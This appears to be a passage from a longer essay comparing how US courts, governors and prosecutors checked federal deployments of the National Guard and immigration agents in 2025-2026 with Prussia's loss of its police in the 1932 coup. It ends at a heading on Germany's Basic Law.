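In Portland, Judge Karin Immergut first blocked the administration from using Oregon's own Guard. When it sent California guardsmen instead, she issued a second order on 5 October barring any guardsmen from deploying in Oregon. The government appealed only the first order. On 20 October a Ninth Circuit panel suspended that order by two votes to one in *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025), applying the deferential standard from the Los Angeles case. According to the L.A. Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard*, the Justice Department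 later admitted that some of the data behind that decision was false.

A larger panel vacated the suspension and agreed to rehear the case. In a statement published in December, Judge Jay Bybee urged his colleagues to reconsider their deference (Ninth Circuit, 2025). He cited the constitutional clause requiring the national government to protect each state against domestic violence when the state asks for help. He wrote that the founders had debated this clause together with the power to call out the militia, so the history of one should guide the reading of the other. He took no position on who should win. Immergut meanwhile held a full trial and permanently barred the deployment, finding no lawful basis for it "even giving great deference" to the president.

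In Chicago, Judge April Perry blocked the deployment on 10 October. The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Illinois, let the 300 guardsmen remain in federal service but kept the ban on deploying them. It gave the president "substantial deference" but concluded that the facts did not justify his actions. The government complained to the Supreme Court that the Seventh Circuit was "judicially micromanaging" the commander in chief's choice of forces (filing quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago*).

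Two appeals courts both said they were deferring to the president, yet they reached opposite results on broadly similar protests, partly because the Seventh Circuit gave more weight to the trial judge's findings of fact than the Ninth Circuit panels had. A governor's chances of blocking a deployment therefore depended on where the president sent the troops and which judges heard the case.

### What "regular forces" means

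Almost everyone in these cases had assumed that "the regular forces" meant civilian federal officers, such as ICE agents, so the president could call the Guard when those officers could not cope. Perry studied the history of the statute and concluded that the words meant the full-time military. On appeal, Illinois did not defend her reading and the Seventh Circuit did not rule on it. Marty Lederman, a law professor at Georgetown University, then argued for it in a brief to the Supreme Court, and the justices asked both sides to respond.

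On 23 December 2025 the Court refused, by six votes to three, to lift the ban on deploying the Guard in Illinois. Five justices gave the reasoning in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Illinois* (2025):

1. "Regular forces" probably means the regular military, so the president must be unable to execute the laws with soldiers.
2. That condition makes sense only where soldiers could lawfully execute the laws in the first place.
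3. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids that, and the government had named no statute that made an exception.
4. The government relied instead on an inherent presidential power to protect federal staff and property. But it had long maintained that protecting them is not "executing the laws", which is how it avoided the Posse Comitatus Act. If so, protection could not count as executing the laws under Section 12406 either.

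Oddly, the definition requires a president to consider the army before the part-time soldiers who live nearby. *Trump v. Illinois*, an analysis in the online law journal Just Security, draws on Lederman's explanation that when Congress wrote the provision in 1908, the state militias had a reputation for poor discipline and bloodshed, and people considered the regular army more reliable and less partisan.

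The second step is easier to dispute, because the statute does not mention the military's legal authority, but there is a good reason for it. Without that step, a president could cite the Posse Comitatus Act, declare himself legally "unable" to use soldiers, and call the Guard almost whenever he liked.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh accepted the definition but would have ruled only that Trump had not yet determined that the military, as distinct from civilian officers, was unable to do the job. A president could fix that omission with a new memorandum. Kavanaugh warned that, under the majority's reasoning, the president apparently could not use this provision to call up local guardsmen if a mob threatened to storm the federal courthouse in Philadelphia and regular soldiers could not arrive in time. He also warned that presidents might respond to the ruling by using regular troops more often.

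### The dissents

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas, objected first to how the Court had reached its answer. Illinois had told the trial judge that "regular forces" meant civilian officers, and changed its position only after the justices raised the question. Alito thought the Court had given Illinois its winning argument and then decided major questions without a hearing. The complaint is serious because the ruling has such wide effects, although both sides were able to file further briefs.

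Alito argued that the majority had added words to the statute. He said people ordinarily call themselves "unable" to do something when the law forbids it, as a driver with a suspended licence is unable to drive to work. He added that the majority's reading seemed to let guardsmen arrest migrants but not guard a building, which reverses the traditional American preference for using soldiers to protect rather than to police. He also doubted that the Posse Comitatus Act applies to federalised guardsmen, a question the Court has never decided.

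Alito's account of the facts was the strongest part of the case for the government. By early October more than 30 federal officers in the Chicago area had been injured. On 4 October ten cars boxed in a vehicle carrying Border Patrol agents, and two of them rammed it. A Chicago police dispatcher's message about the ramming read "NO UNITS WILL RESPOND TO THIS". In the suburb of Broadview, which has an ICE processing centre, federal officers called the local police three times one day in September and nobody came. Perry had relied partly on statements that state and local police could handle the protests. Alito answered that being able to help did not mean they were willing to.

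On Alito's reading, a state that refuses to cooperate by withholding its police makes it easier for the president to take its Guard, because the refusal adds to the evidence that federal officers cannot cope. On the majority's reading, a shortage of civilian officers does not by itself give him that power, so a state can withhold its police without strengthening the case for taking its Guard.

Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented more cautiously. He would have accepted the meaning both parties originally gave to "regular forces", and under that meaning he thought the officers' sworn statements justified a stay. He left every larger question for another case, including when, if ever, the Constitution lets the national government use professional soldiers for policing at home.

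### The withdrawal and the ruling of October 2026

Breyer had also ruled on the later call-ups before the Supreme Court issued its order. The government had argued that once a president lawfully federalises guardsmen, no court may ever review an extension of their service. Breyer called this "shocking", because it would let a president keep a permanent police force of state troops, and on 10 December he ordered an end to the federalisation. The Ninth Circuit paused part of his order. After *Trump v. Illinois* the administration stopped resisting, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Guard Troops in LA to Return to Newsom's Control* (2025), and on 31 December the appeals court lifted its pause, allowing command to return to Newsom. Trump announced he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, and promised to "come back, perhaps in a much different and stronger form".

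The original California appeal was still pending in 2026, and the government asked to drop it. Courts usually allow this, but the panel had already heard the arguments and begun preparing its decision, and on 23 October 2026 it refused by two votes to one. According to RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026), a hostile report on a conservative site, the majority was concerned that a party could abandon any appeal it expected to lose, avoid a binding precedent and bring the same arguments back later. The majority did not accuse the government of attempting this, but thought the possibility was reason enough to refuse. The panel did let the government drop a second, less advanced appeal about the extensions.

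The same three judges had sided with Trump in June 2025. Two of them, Jennifer Sung, a Biden appointee, and Eric Miller, a Trump appointee, now ruled that the Los Angeles call-up was unlawful. They followed the Supreme Court's reading of "regular forces", then considered whether there had been a rebellion, a question the panel had not reached before. Sung wrote that a rebellion is a violent, armed, organised and open uprising against the government as a whole, and that the administration had shown nothing close to one. The president's claim failed even under the deferential standard. The majority also held that he had encroached on Congress's power to call out the militia and violated California's rights.

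Mark Bennett, also a Trump appointee, dissented from both rulings. He would have let the government withdraw and sent the case back to the trial court, which could apply the Supreme Court's decision without a broad published opinion on constitutional questions. He had a point, because the troops had been home for months and the ruling brought California no immediate relief. But Trump had promised to return, and a dismissal would have left the government freer to defend another call-up under the same statute. In *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, the law professor Somin (2026), who had criticised the 2025 decision, also saw little immediate effect but considerable importance for later emergencies. The opinion concerns preliminary relief and is not a final judgment, but it binds later panels in the western states unless a larger panel or the Supreme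 Court changes it.

Three days later the same appeals court ruled against the administration in a dispute about the November elections. The administration had sued California over voters it suspected of being noncitizens, and wanted the state to set aside about 20,000 mail ballots. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Ninth Circuit dismisses Trump administration's appeal over 20,000 California mail ballots* reports that the administration gave the trial judge 15 hours to rule, mostly overnight, before appealing her failure to do so. Bennett voted with the majority to dismiss the appeal. Newsom described both the lawsuit and the takeover of the Guard as attempts to seize powers that belong to others, although the administration pursued the ballots through the courts.

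### What a president can still do

The Insurrection Act remains available, because neither the majority in *Trump v. Illinois* nor Kavanaugh limited it. Its two provisions that let a president act without a governor's request are broader than Section 12406, and the older precedents on judicial review of its use favour the president. *Martin v. Mott* concerned one of the act's predecessors, and in 1849 the Supreme Court extended the same reasoning to an internal revolt in Rhode Island. Just Security points out, however, that both provisions concern obstacles to executing the law, while the government has insisted that guarding federal staff and buildings is not executing the law. To use the act to guard them, the government might have to abandon that position, which supports its claim of inherent power. This would be awkward for government lawyers, but a determined president would probably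 accept it.

He could also rely on that inherent power to send regular soldiers, though the majority did not decide whether it exists. The government weakened its own argument in the Illinois case by telling the justices that regular troops would be worse suited than guardsmen to guarding buildings in American cities, and that using them could "significantly impede" immigration enforcement. If the president sent the army, governors would also lose their simplest legal complaint, because he would not be taking any troops from their command.

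The rulings also do not affect deployments that governors agree to. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Chicago over Trump in dispute over Guard* (2025) notes that the case covers only deployments over a home governor's objection, and quotes Louisiana's Republican governor, Jeff Landry, on his own plans for a Guard deployment. Tennessee's governor agreed to the use of the Guard in Memphis, so the president did not need Section 12406. Washington, D.C., has no governor to object, and the president commands the local Guard. The deployment there was continuing in October 2026 under a different legal provision, according to UA.News' *US court rules Trump's California National Guard deployment unlawful*, which summarises a report by The Hill.

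In August 2025 Trump also ordered the defence secretary to have each state's Guard train members to quell civil disturbances, and to maintain a quick-reaction force that could deploy anywhere in the country. The order builds on federal control over Guard training, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Perpich*. Governors still command these units between federal missions and could use them for their own emergencies. But a president who finds a lawful way to call them up, or a governor willing to lend them, would have a riot force already assembled and trained.

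### Why the troops left

Before Little Rock, the Army surveyed Arkansas guardsmen because it doubted they would obey. In 2025 the decisive events happened in court. Guardsmen reported for federal duty, stood outside federal buildings and travelled to other states, and none of the rulings depended on a soldier's refusal. No commander had to choose between a judge's order and the president's, because the administration accepted the orders it could not get suspended.

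Federalism contributed to this result without requiring much courage from anyone. Because the Guard ordinarily belongs to the states, Congress had set conditions for taking it, and a governor who lost it had a legal injury and a staff of lawyers. Suing carried little risk, and for a Democratic governor it was also popular. Madison expected officials' ambition to work in roughly this way. But the suits could succeed only if judges ruled for the governors, which three judges did not do in June 2025, and if the president then complied.

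The administration looked for ways around the court orders before it complied. Within a day of Immergut's first order, which covered Oregon's guardsmen, it was sending California's. After she barred the deployment of California's guardsmen too, it still had 200 of them stationed in Portland on 31 October. It gave up the troops after the Supreme Court ruled.

It is hard to know how much to infer from Trump's obedience to the courts, because he lost little by giving up the troops. His homeland security secretary had declared the Los Angeles mission a success in August, after 4,481 arrests, and about 100 guardsmen remained there by December. A president who believed he needed soldiers to stay in power would have a much stronger reason to ignore a court. The guardsmen and their officers would then have to decide whom to obey, and *Martin v. Mott* is a discouraging precedent for any who refused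 the president. The 2025 and 2026 rulings established that a governor can challenge a call-up in court, but did not decide whether a guardsman may refuse one on the same grounds.

### The four questions in California, Oregon and Illinois

1. Who commands the force? The governors commanded it until Hegseth's orders took effect, and the president commanded it afterwards. California's last federalised guardsmen became Newsom's again after the ruling of 31 December 2025.
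2. Who may lawfully take it over? The president may, but since *Trump v. Illinois* he probably cannot use the "regular forces" condition unless he also has legal authority to use the army for law enforcement. The Insurrection Act remains a way round that limit.
3. Who pays for it and supplies it? Washington paid, because the guardsmen were in federal service. California bore a different cost, losing the use of troops who fight wildfires and drug smuggling.
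4. Whose obedience decided the outcome? The president's and Hegseth's, after judges had ruled against them. The soldiers obeyed the national executive throughout, so the check would have failed if the executive had defied the courts and the soldiers had continued to obey.

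## Minneapolis 2026: state police and prosecutors facing federal agents

While judges were still deciding whether President Trump could keep National Guard troops in Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago, his administration began an operation in Minnesota using officers from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and the Border Patrol. These officers already answered to the president, so no governor could object to losing them, and the rulings on the Guard did not apply.

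### Three thousand agents in one state

Operation Metro Surge began in Minneapolis and Saint Paul on 4 December 2025. On 6 January 2026 DHS announced that it was sending 2,000 officers. By 26 January, according to a Justice Department lawyer, at least 2,000 ICE officers and 1,000 from Customs and Border Protection were taking part, about five times the Minneapolis police force of about 600 officers. The administration reversed the states' usual advantage in police numbers by concentrating its officers, which it could do in only a few places at a time.

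On 7 January the ICE agent Jonathan Ross shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old American, in her car. Federal officials said she had run him over and he had fired in self-defence. Eyewitnesses and journalists disputed this. On 24 January two Customs and Border Protection officers killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old nurse who had been filming agents and directing traffic. Pretti had a licensed handgun, and bystander video shows an agent taking it from his holster about a second before another agent opened fire.

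### What Walz did with the Guard and the police

Governor Tim Walz put the National Guard on standby after Good's death and sent guardsmen to support local police after Pretti's. He did not order guardsmen or state troopers to come between federal agents and the people they wanted to arrest. On 15 January Trump had threatened to invoke the Insurrection Act, and a clash between state and federal officers would have given him his best reason to invoke it. Walz would then probably have lost command of the Guard.

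Local police spent much of January dealing with the effects of the operation. On 9 January more than 1,000 people protested outside a Minneapolis hotel where they believed ICE officers were staying. After some of them damaged property, city police declared the gathering unlawful, and 30 people were arrested. The city put its police overtime for the month at $5 million.

Local officials also used their powers as property owners and employers. Mayor Jacob Frey of Minneapolis banned federal officers from using city property as a staging area, and two counties issued guidance to staff on dealing with ICE agents on county premises. Such measures rest on the anti-commandeering rule, and they work best when agents need a local official's help. Saint Paul's mayor had forbidden immigration enforcement on city property, but on 28 January agents detained a volunteer delivery driver at a community centre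 there.

Minnesota, Minneapolis and Saint Paul sued on 12 January to stop the operation. They argued that a deployment this large used up local police resources, which amounted to commandeering them. On 31 January Judge Katherine Menendez refused to halt it because she found the merits of the two sides' positions unclear. Three days earlier the state's chief federal judge, Patrick Schiltz, had found that ICE had violated at least 96 court orders in Minnesota since the start of the year. The administration had eventually complied in the Guard cases, but in Minnesota ICE was often ignoring the orders judges issued in individual cases.

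### Why the operation shrank

The operation began to shrink after Pretti's death, when even some Republicans criticised the administration. Trump phoned Walz and sent Tom Homan, his border adviser, to replace Gregory Bovino, the Border Patrol official who had been running the operation. More than 60 chief executives of Minnesota companies called for de-escalation. On 29 January eight Republican senators joined every Democrat in blocking a spending bill that included money for DHS.

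On 4 February Homan withdrew 700 agents, saying that increased cooperation from local law enforcement had freed them for work elsewhere. The operation formally ended on 12 February, though about 650 officers remained in early March. If Homan's explanation was accurate, some local agencies provided part of the help they had withheld in exchange for fewer agents on the streets. His explanation may also have been a way to retreat without admitting it. DHS called the operation a success, according to WABE's *Minnesota sues Trump administration over shootings*. Agents had made at least 3,789 arrests, but fewer than a quarter of those arrested had a criminal record.

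Public anger over two deaths seems to have been the main cause of the withdrawal, and the state's governor and mayors gave that anger official support. The withdrawal happened without a court order or compulsion by state forces.

### How federal officials kept the evidence

Minnesota's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension (BCA) normally investigates police shootings in the state. *Hennepin County Attorney’s Office, State of Minnesota, Bureau of Criminal Apprehension sue* (2026) gives a timeline of how federal officials shut the BCA out. The timeline is specific, although the Hennepin County Attorney, the elected prosecutor for Minneapolis, is a party to the dispute and published it when she went to court over the evidence.

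On the day Good died, the BCA and the FBI agreed to investigate together. BCA agents were waiting at a federal building to join the officers' interviews when they learned they could not attend. That evening the US attorney, the chief federal prosecutor in the state, confirmed that the federal side would share no evidence. A week later, after an ICE agent shot and wounded a Venezuelan man named Julio Sosa-Celis, the two agencies again started working together, but the cooperation again stopped. When Pretti died, federal agents physically blocked the BCA from the scene, and the FBI's senior agent in the city said he had orders to keep state investigators out.

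Federal agents refused entry to the Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension (BCA) even though it had a warrant from a state judge, according to *No 'Absolute Immunity' Means Minnesota Can (And Must) Prosecute Federal Agents*, a former prosecutor's article in The National Memo. The state then got a federal court order protecting the evidence from destruction, but state investigators still could not examine it.

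Prosecutors next made a *Touhy* demand, a formal request for a federal agency's testimony and records, named after a 1951 Supreme Court case. ICE refused to hand over anything about Good. On 24 March the county, the state and the BCA sued the Justice Department and DHS for evidence in all three shootings. A federal judge ordered the government to produce the unredacted Good file, but only for the court's private review (FOX 9, *Renee Good shooting*). The order came in the case of another man, Muñoz-Guatemala, and not at Minnesota's request. His lawyer argued that the file could bear on Ross's conduct and credibility (The Advocate).

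### When a state may prosecute a federal officer

The day after Good's death, Vice President JD Vance said the agent had "absolute immunity", and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said Minnesota had no jurisdiction. Carolyn Shapiro, a former solicitor general of Illinois, called Noem's claim "simply false" in CBS News' *Does ICE agent in Renee Good's shooting have "absolute immunity"*.

Federal officers have a narrower protection under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law. A state therefore may not punish a federal officer for properly doing a federal job. Under the usual test, an officer is immune if federal law authorised what he was doing and he did no more than was "necessary and proper" to do it. The Supreme Court established this in 1890, when it stopped California from trying a US marshal who had killed a man attacking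 one of its justices.

*Can States Prosecute Federal Officials?* (Godar 2025) shows that the test leaves much to individual judges. Courts disagree on whether an officer needs authority for the specific act or only needs to have been acting within his general duties. They also disagree on whether to consider what he believed or only whether a reasonable officer would have acted that way. Disputed facts can allow a prosecution to go to trial. When two soldiers said they had shot a fleeing thief but witnesses said he had surrendered, the Supreme Court in 1906 let Pennsylvania try them, and a jury acquitted them.

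States have used this power for good and bad causes. In the 1850s Wisconsin arrested two deputy marshals for capturing a man who had escaped slavery. After the 1962 riot against a Black student's enrolment at the University of Mississippi, Mississippi charged the chief US marshal over his order to use tear gas. Federal courts stopped both prosecutions. Godar finds that states have generally not won valid convictions in cases meant to frustrate federal policy, but have had more success prosecuting crimes that had little to do with an officer's duties.

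An officer can also move ("remove") the case to a federal court if the charge relates to his work and he has a plausible federal defence. State prosecutors still bring the case under state law, but a federal judge hears it. Removal does not decide whether the officer is immune. Congress created this right because a hostile state court could otherwise block federal law by jailing the people who enforce it.

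State charges have an advantage over federal ones because a president can order the Justice Department to drop a federal case and can pardon a federal crime, but he cannot do either in a state case.

### Two agents in the dock

Mary Moriarty, the Hennepin County attorney, has charged two agents over separate incidents. Neither is accused of killing Good or Pretti.

Christian Castro shot Sosa-Celis in the leg through the front door of a house on 14 January. Noem described the shooting as a response to attempted murder with snow shovels and brooms, and federal prosecutors charged Sosa-Celis and another man, Alfredo Aljorna. A month later the prosecutors dropped the case, and the acting head of ICE said two agents appeared to have lied under oath. On 18 May Moriarty charged Castro with four counts of assault and one of falsely reporting a crime. She said nobody had hit him and he had faced no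 threat when he fired, according to Reason's *A State Assault Case Against an ICE Agent Could Illustrate the Limits* (2026). An immunity defence would require him to show that firing through a closed door was a reasonable way of carrying out his duties.

Castro was by then in Texas, where officers arrested him on 29 May. Governor Greg Abbott refused to sign Minnesota's extradition papers. The Constitution requires states to return fugitives, but Abbott questioned whether Castro was one, since DHS had reassigned him to his home state after the shooting (KSL's *ICE agent charged with assault, lying about shooting, jailed in Minnesota*). Minnesota sued, but a federal judge declined to order his immediate extradition. Texas released Castro on 27 August because its law limits such detention to 90 days.

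After a federal indictment for lying to investigators, Castro turned himself in to federal authorities in Texas. He then drove to Minneapolis under an agreement to surrender, and was minutes from his lawyer's office when BCA agents arrested him on 16 September. He later pleaded not guilty to six federal counts of making false statements (CBS News' *ICE officer Christian Castro pleads not guilty to lying to FBI*). He also plans to plead not guilty in state court, where a hearing was set for 3 November (Texas Public Radio's *ICE agent appears in Minnesota court to face charges in the shooting*, 2026). DHS calls the state's case an unlawful "political stunt".

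The second agent, Gregory Morgan, faces two assault charges for allegedly pointing his pistol at two people in a car on Highway 62 on 5 February. Prosecutors call the episode road rage and say he had been driving a rented, unmarked vehicle on the hard shoulder to get past traffic. Morgan says that the other car swerved towards him and braked, that he feared an ambush, and that he held the gun defensively without aiming it at anyone.

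Before any trial, Judge Nancy Brasel must decide whether a federal or a state court will hear the case. At a hearing in October, state prosecutors took Morgan through traffic-camera footage frame by frame. But the two people in the car refused to testify, invoking their right against self-incrimination, because the Justice Department had suggested their driving was criminal. Federal rules limited what an ICE training expert could say, and Brasel told a government lawyer she was "not certain at all" that the rules were "being applied faithfully" (FOX 9's *ICE agent’s legal fate now rests with judge after emotional testimony*). Morgan's lawyers filed further arguments on 19 November, and IBTimes UK's *Minnesota ICE Agent Assault Case Centres on Road Rage Allegations* reported that Brasel had not yet ruled.

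Both prosecutions depended on evidence that federal officials could not withhold. In Castro's case, Sosa-Celis's wife had streamed her emergency call online, the door had a bullet hole in it, and the federal government had already abandoned its own account. Morgan's case had the traffic camera footage. In the Good and Pretti cases, by contrast, federal officials held the officers' statements and much of the physical evidence.

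### Letting victims sue

A criminal case needs a willing prosecutor, so some states have also given victims a way to sue. A federal statute lets people sue state and local officers who violate their constitutional rights, but no equivalent statute covers federal officers. The Supreme Court has almost closed off the few suits against them that it once allowed. People can sue the United States for some injuries, but a 1988 law shields individual federal employees from most ordinary injury claims.

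That shield has an exception for suits over violations of the Constitution, and the new state laws try to use it by letting people sue federal officers for such violations under state law. Illinois passed a law of this kind for immigration enforcement in December 2025, and the Justice Department sued the state within weeks. New York was among the states that acted in 2026. Officers will probably raise Supremacy Clause immunity in these suits too, so the laws may allow people to sue without settling whether they can win.

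Existing remedies have had mixed results in Minnesota. In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit by the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union over the use of force against protesters and observers (O'Neal 2026, *ACLU ICE lawsuit over use of force during Operation Metro Surge dismissed*). Good's family has since sued the United States, the officer and other officials (Law360, *Family Of Renée Good Sues Feds Over Fatal ICE Shooting*).

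### Did federalism hold?

The political scientist Nicholas Jacobs sees Minneapolis as a case of federalism holding off authoritarianism. The best evidence for his view is the fate of federal officials who objected. More than a dozen federal prosecutors resigned after the Justice Department declined to open a civil rights investigation into Good's death. The prosecutor handling Castro's case told the victims that his superiors had blocked civil rights charges over his "strongest possible" objections, and the department fired him days after the news site ProPublica published his email. Moriarty and the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, were elected by Minnesota voters and could keep working. Landau and colleagues had argued before the event that officials whom the president cannot dismiss are harder to bring into line.

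National politics contributed at least as much to the agents' withdrawal as federalism, which Jacobs credits for it. If the videos had been less clear, or if senators from the president's party had stayed quiet, the agents might have remained for months while the state's lawsuits continued.

*Agonistic Federalism* (2026), an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes a "zero-sum, no-holds-barred" contest between the federal government and the states over both policy and who has the power to decide it. The article identifies three federal tactics: exploiting states' dependence on joint programmes, withdrawing public services they rely on, and turning policy disputes into criminal cases. Trump's threat to cut off all federal money to Minnesota fits the first tactic. The article does not call this armed conflict, and it notes that states did not at first respond in kind. But it warns that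 they may come under pressure to do so, and that the cycle of retaliation could end in authoritarian rule or national break-up.

Abbott's refusal to return Castro is an example of the same hostility between states. It also suggests that state prosecution is less independent than it looks, because a governor allied with the president can shelter a defendant who leaves the prosecuting state.

The administration says that Minnesota's leaders obstructed lawful enforcement and that Democrats encouraged the resistance that led to the deaths. Agents did face hostility. Morgan testified that people had thrown rocks at him and called him racial slurs. Withholding local help can also make arrests more dangerous, because agents who cannot pick someone up from a county jail have to find him on the street.

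The administration failed in court to support its obstruction claim against the state's leaders. On 20 January the Justice Department served subpoenas on Walz, Ellison, two mayors and two county boards. A federal judge quashed them, finding that their "dominant purpose" was to coerce officials into helping with immigration enforcement and to punish them for refusing. The department could not identify any county employee who had obstructed an officer after reading the counties' guidance. *Court quashes DOJ’s retaliatory subpoena of AG Ellison’s Office* (2026), the source for this account, comes from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, an interested party, but it quotes the opinion at length. The ruling concerned officials and does not excuse protesters who threw things at agents.

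Minnesota's measures worked when they didn't depend on federal cooperation. The state could withhold its own staff, gather its own video and bring charges in its own courts, none of which required a soldier or police officer to refuse an order. Moriarty's office also set up an online portal where the public could submit evidence about Good's death. The state's efforts stalled when it needed something under federal control, such as a crime scene, an agent's statement or an expert free to answer questions. A judge could order federal officials to give access, but that could take months, during which the FBI controlled the evidence.

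### The four questions in Minnesota

1. Who commands the force? Walz commanded the Guard and the state police, and mayors and sheriffs directed local officers. The president commanded the federal agents throughout.
2. Who may lawfully take it over? The president could have taken the Guard under the Insurrection Act, but had no power to take over the police. He had little need of either, because he had enough agents of his own.
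3. Who pays for it and supplies it? The state, counties and cities pay for most of their own policing, and bore the extra cost of the surge. Congress pays for ICE, which gave senators a hold over the operation that Minnesota lacked.
4. Whose obedience decided the outcome? FBI and DHS personnel obeyed orders to shut out state investigators, and the BCA did not try to force its way in. That decided who held the evidence. Trump's own decision ended the surge, under political pressure, and no state officer had to disobey anyone to bring it about.

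## Prussia 1932 and the German rules written afterwards

Minnesota's governor never asked his police to block federal agents, but in July 1932 the ministers of Prussia, by far the largest German state, had to decide whether to order theirs to resist the national government. They had about 90,000 police, and the national army, the Reichswehr, had 100,000 men. The ministers gave no order to resist and lost control of the police in an afternoon, and six months later the Nazis controlled the force.

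### The takeover of 20 July 1932

The Social Democrats, the Catholic Centre Party and a smaller liberal party had governed Prussia together since 1920. In the state election of April 1932 the Nazis and the Communists won 219 of the 423 seats between them. They would not govern together, and the other parties had too few seats for a majority, so the cabinet of the Social Democratic premier, Otto Braun, stayed on as a caretaker. Bavaria, Saxony and several other states also had caretaker governments, and the national government left them in office.

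Franz von Papen, who became chancellor in June 1932, had no majority in parliament and owed his position to President Paul von Hindenburg. He wanted an authoritarian state and eventually a restored monarchy, and the Social Democrats who ran Prussia were in his way. In mid-June his government lifted a ban on the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force, and street violence increased. On 17 July a Nazi march through Altona, a Prussian town next to Hamburg, ended in shooting that killed 17 people and injured some 80, according to The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1932).

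Hindenburg signed the decree deposing the Prussian government on 14 July, three days before the street fighting in Altona, and left the date blank for Papen to fill in. Papen's justification was that Prussia could no longer keep order, an excuse the British magazine called "transparent enough".

The *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order* (1932) made the chancellor commissioner for Prussia, let him dismiss the Prussian ministers, and gave him and his appointees all the ministers' powers. It set no end date.

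Hindenburg relied on Article 48 of the constitution. Paragraph 1 let the president use the army against a state that failed in its duties to the Reich, the country as a whole. Paragraph 2 let him take the measures needed to restore public order anywhere in the country. President Friedrich Ebert, himself a Social Democrat, had used Article 48 in 1923 to remove a government in Saxony that included Communists. Ebert had some reason to doubt that Saxony's ministers would use their police to defend the constitution, but nobody seriously doubted that Prussia's would.

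On the morning of 20 July Papen summoned three Prussian ministers and told them of the decree. Braun was ill at home. Carl Severing, the interior minister, said he would yield only to force. JTA's *Martial Law Declared in Prussia* (1932) reported his words abroad the next day. A second decree declared a state of emergency in Berlin and the surrounding province and gave the defence minister, General Kurt von Schleicher, executive power there, including command of the uniformed police.

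That afternoon the police chief whom Papen had just appointed came to Severing's office with two officers, and Severing let them lead him out. According to an October 1932 newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, Severing returned to find 100 soldiers with orders to use force.

Soldiers occupied the interior ministry and the police headquarters. They arrested the three men best placed to direct resistance: Albert Grzesinski, the Berlin police chief; his deputy, Bernhard Weiß; and Magnus Heimannsberg, who commanded the uniformed police. The army released them the next day, after they promised in writing to stop carrying out official duties. Papen's commissioners then began replacing republican officials with conservatives, particularly in the police.

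### Why the ministers did not resist

The Social Democrats' national executive had decided on 16 July, before the coup, not to fight with the means it had. Its leaders expected that a clash between police and army would start a civil war. They also ruled out a general strike, which had defeated a right-wing coup in 1920, because so many workers were unemployed. They could still go to court, and a national election was due on 31 July. Severing later explained that he had not wanted to be brave at his officers' expense. Braun, writing in exile, argued that lightly armed police could not have beaten the army.

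Otto Klepper, the Prussian finance minister, gave a different account a year later. He thought Papen and his interior minister looked very uncertain when Severing refused to go. Klepper proposed an hour's recess to plan a response, but Severing stayed in his seat and said he had nothing to discuss. According to Klepper, Papen's state secretary only then gave the order that set the army in motion. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propagandist, wrote in his diary the next day that the left had missed its great hour.

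Historians have disagreed about whether the Prussian ministers should have resisted. Karl Dietrich Bracher, whose study of the republic's collapse appeared in 1955, criticised their passivity and thought that even a failed show of resistance would have strengthened the republic's supporters for what came later. Hagen Schulze, Braun's biographer, and Heinrich August Winkler, a historian of the labour movement, were more sympathetic. They argued that the government had just lost an election, that its supporters were exhausted, and that it would probably have lost a civil war in which the SA fought beside the army.

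I find the second view more convincing about the fighting itself. Prussia's police were scattered across about two-thirds of the country, they had no artillery, and the SA was much larger. But Bracher's critics do not fully answer Klepper's point, which was about deterrence. Papen needed only to think that a battle was likely in order to back down, and the ministers made it clear within the hour that it was not. Klepper had reasons to blame Severing, so his account of how nervous Papen was is weak evidence, but the Social Democrats' decision four days earlier makes it plausible.

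Officers would also have had to choose between two commanders. The state of emergency gave Schleicher legal command of the police in Berlin, so an officer who followed Severing would have been disobeying the president. Severing gave no order to resist, so nobody knows how many officers would have followed him.

### A ruling that left the Reich in control

Prussia went to court the day after the coup. Bavaria, Baden, and the Social Democratic and Centre groups in the Prussian parliament joined the suit. Hamilton had expected states to combine against a national usurper, and some did here, but only as litigants. On 25 July the State Court for the German Reich, the constitutional court of the time, refused to suspend the decree while it considered the case, partly because Prussia could not yet prove that it would suffer harm.

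Arnold Brecht, a senior Prussian official, argued at the October hearing that Papen's government had stirred up the unrest by lifting the ban on the SA. The Reich's lawyer, Georg Gottheiner, denied any deal with the Nazis and accused Prussia of favouring the Communists.

In its judgment of 25 October the court found that Prussia had not failed in its duties, so the president could not use paragraph 1. But it accepted that public order was in danger, so paragraph 2 allowed him to transfer Prussian powers temporarily to a commissioner. He could not remove the ministers from office altogether or stop them representing Prussia in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states.

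Braun's cabinet regained its formal status and the right to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, but Papen's commissioners kept control of the ministries and the police. The court accepted the disorder as sufficient grounds for the intervention, which let the Reich benefit from violence that its own policy had made worse.

### Göring and the Prussian police

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and put Hermann Göring in charge of the Prussian interior ministry as a commissioner. The page *Election for the Prussian State Parliament*, in the online source collection German History in Documents and Images, singles out the Prussian police as a prize for the Nazis. Papen's commissioners had already removed many officials likely to object, and Göring replaced more police chiefs with Nazis and their allies.

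On 17 February Göring ordered the police to support the nationalist paramilitaries and to use their guns freely against organisations "hostile to the state". He promised to protect officers who fired and threatened to discipline those who held back. Five days later he enrolled about 50,000 auxiliary police, mostly from the SA and SS. After the Reichstag, the national parliament building, burned on 27 February, police and auxiliaries arrested thousands of Communists and other opponents. A decree issued the next day let the national government take over the powers of any state that failed to keep order. By mid-March the government had used the decree to install commissioners in the states the Nazis did not yet control, including Bavaria.

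Resistance in 1932 might not have kept the police out of Nazi hands, because Hitler, with Hindenburg's signature, could have deposed Braun in 1933 just as Papen had done. But he would have had to do it openly, against ministers and police chiefs still in their posts, during an election campaign.

### What the Basic Law allows

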